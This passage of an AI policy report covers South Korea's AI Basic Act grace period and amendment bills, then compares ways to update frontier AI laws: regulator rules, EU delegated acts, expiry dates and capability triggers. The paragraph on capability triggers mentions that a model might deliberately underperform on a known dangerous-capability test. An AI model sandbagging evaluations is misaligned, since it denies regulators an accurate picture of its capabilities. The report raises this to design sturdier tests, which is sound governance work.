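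The grace period is due to end in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension because important standards were still unsettled, the Korean newspaper ETNews reported. In a survey of 101 startups released in January, only 2% said they had a plan and were preparing to comply. The government has not announced whether it will extend the period.

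These complaints concern labels on AI-generated content and the rules for high-impact uses, which affect many ordinary businesses. They are not a good reason to postpone duties for a handful of frontier developers, but the Act's single grace period covers those duties too. A drafter can avoid this by giving the frontier duties their own start date, as the EU did.

South Korea has also been revising its law almost continuously. The legislature passed a first set of amendments on 30 December 2025, before the Act had begun to apply (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). In late March the science ministry set up a group of about 50 people to propose improvements, and detailed drafting started in September (ZDNet Korea). ETNews reported on 9 December that the draft keeps regulation to a minimum and leaves AI agents to existing law for now.

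Legislators have been less patient, introducing nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, by the count in Ahn 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety. These bills show that a country can pass an imperfect law and improve it. But a company that builds its systems around provisional rules may have to rebuild them when the rules change, as an AI developer quoted in the employers' report said.

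### Ways to change a law

The table compares six ways to keep a frontier law current.

| Method | Example | Who decides | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to the legislature | California | Legislators | A year or more |
| Rules by a regulator | New York | Department of Financial Services | Several months |
| Delegated act | EU | Commission, subject to a veto | Several months |
| Designation of one model | EU | Commission | Weeks or months |
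| Expiry date | June 2026 draft in the US House | Legislators | Set in advance |
| Capability trigger | None of these laws | The body that runs the test | Soon after the test result |

California gives elected legislators the most control. Its technology department must recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If an important development came in February 2027 and legislators waited for the next report, the law might not change until January 2029, almost two years later. Legislators can act without waiting for a report, and a two-thirds majority can make a bill take effect immediately. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, but legislators removed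 that power.

New York's regulator can make rules without a new statute. State procedure normally gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the regulator's express power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The regulator could probably use this power to require reports of stolen model weights even if nobody is hurt, whereas California would need a new law. New York's legislature would probably still have to make any change to which companies the act covers.

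In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure that the AI Act authorises it to adopt alone. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Either can block the change but not rewrite it, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

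Regulators can be slow to decide even when the procedure is fast. The Commission still hasn't updated its threshold, despite the calls in April 2026 to do so. It can designate a single dangerous model more quickly than it can update the threshold, but relying on designation would leave other developers unsure whether their models would be designated next.

A legislative veto also does not guarantee much accountability. British ministers make thousands of regulations under existing statutes, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. A government that gives ministers wide powers over frontier developers should therefore put the main limits in the statute rather than rely on Parliament to intervene later.

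### Expiry dates and capability triggers

An expiry date forces legislators to review a law. That is attractive in a field where today's rules may soon seem misguided, but the whole law can lapse because of an unrelated dispute. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that shared information about attacks, expired on 30 September 2025 when Congress failed to agree on government funding, and Congress did not revive it until November. The June 2026 House draft carried a similar risk because it had a three-year limit.

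A required review avoids this problem because the law stays in force if legislators do nothing. Expiry dates work better for individual provisions that are likely to go out of date. A compute threshold could expire after two years unless the regulator published evidence for keeping it, and the law could name a default to replace it. Expiry dates also suit emergency powers, because officials might otherwise keep them for too long.

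A capability trigger starts a legal duty when a model can do something specific, whatever the date. Suppose a statute requires companies to test their models before release once any model can break into a specified test network, without human help, in more than half of its attempts, and gives them 60 days' notice. If the government's testers confirmed such a result on 1 March 2028, the duty would begin on 30 April. If no model reached that level, the duty would never begin.

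This is an attractive answer to people who think strict rules are premature. They can agree to rules that apply only if the danger becomes real, and legislators don't have to guess when that will happen. A regulator could use the forecasts that developers already make under the EU Code to warn companies when a trigger is close.

The difficulty is choosing a test that will still be valid in a few years. Developers could train a model to do badly on a known test, or the model might underperform deliberately. The test network might also become much easier to attack than real ones, which would trigger the duty too soon. The statute should therefore describe the capability in general terms and let an expert body choose the test, keep some of the test's details secret and publish the reasons for its conclusion. A trigger that covers every large developer at once also gives companies less reason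 to cheat, because a poor result wouldn't exempt a company if a rival's model passed.

Triggers are less useful for duties that help a government discover dangerous capabilities. The law should require incident reports and safety frameworks from a fixed date, because officials may need them to know that a trigger is near.

### Dividing power between legislators and officials

Fast updates matter most for technical details that have little effect on anyone's rights. A regulator should be able to change a reporting form or the method for counting FLOP after a short consultation. Companies and the public have more at stake in the definition of catastrophic risk, the maximum fine and the power to stop a model, so legislators should keep control of those.

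Thresholds fall between the two, because a small change can bring a company under the law or release it. The statute could let the regulator move the threshold within a set range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, after publishing its evidence and consulting for 60 days. Moving it outside that range would need a vote in the legislature. A developer newly covered by a change might get 90 days to write its framework but only two weeks to begin reporting incidents, since reporting takes much less preparation.

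When a danger is too urgent for a consultation, the regulator could issue an emergency rule that takes effect immediately and expires after 90 days unless the legislature confirms it. Legislators would have to vote openly to keep the rule, and companies complying in the meantime would know when it would expire without that vote.
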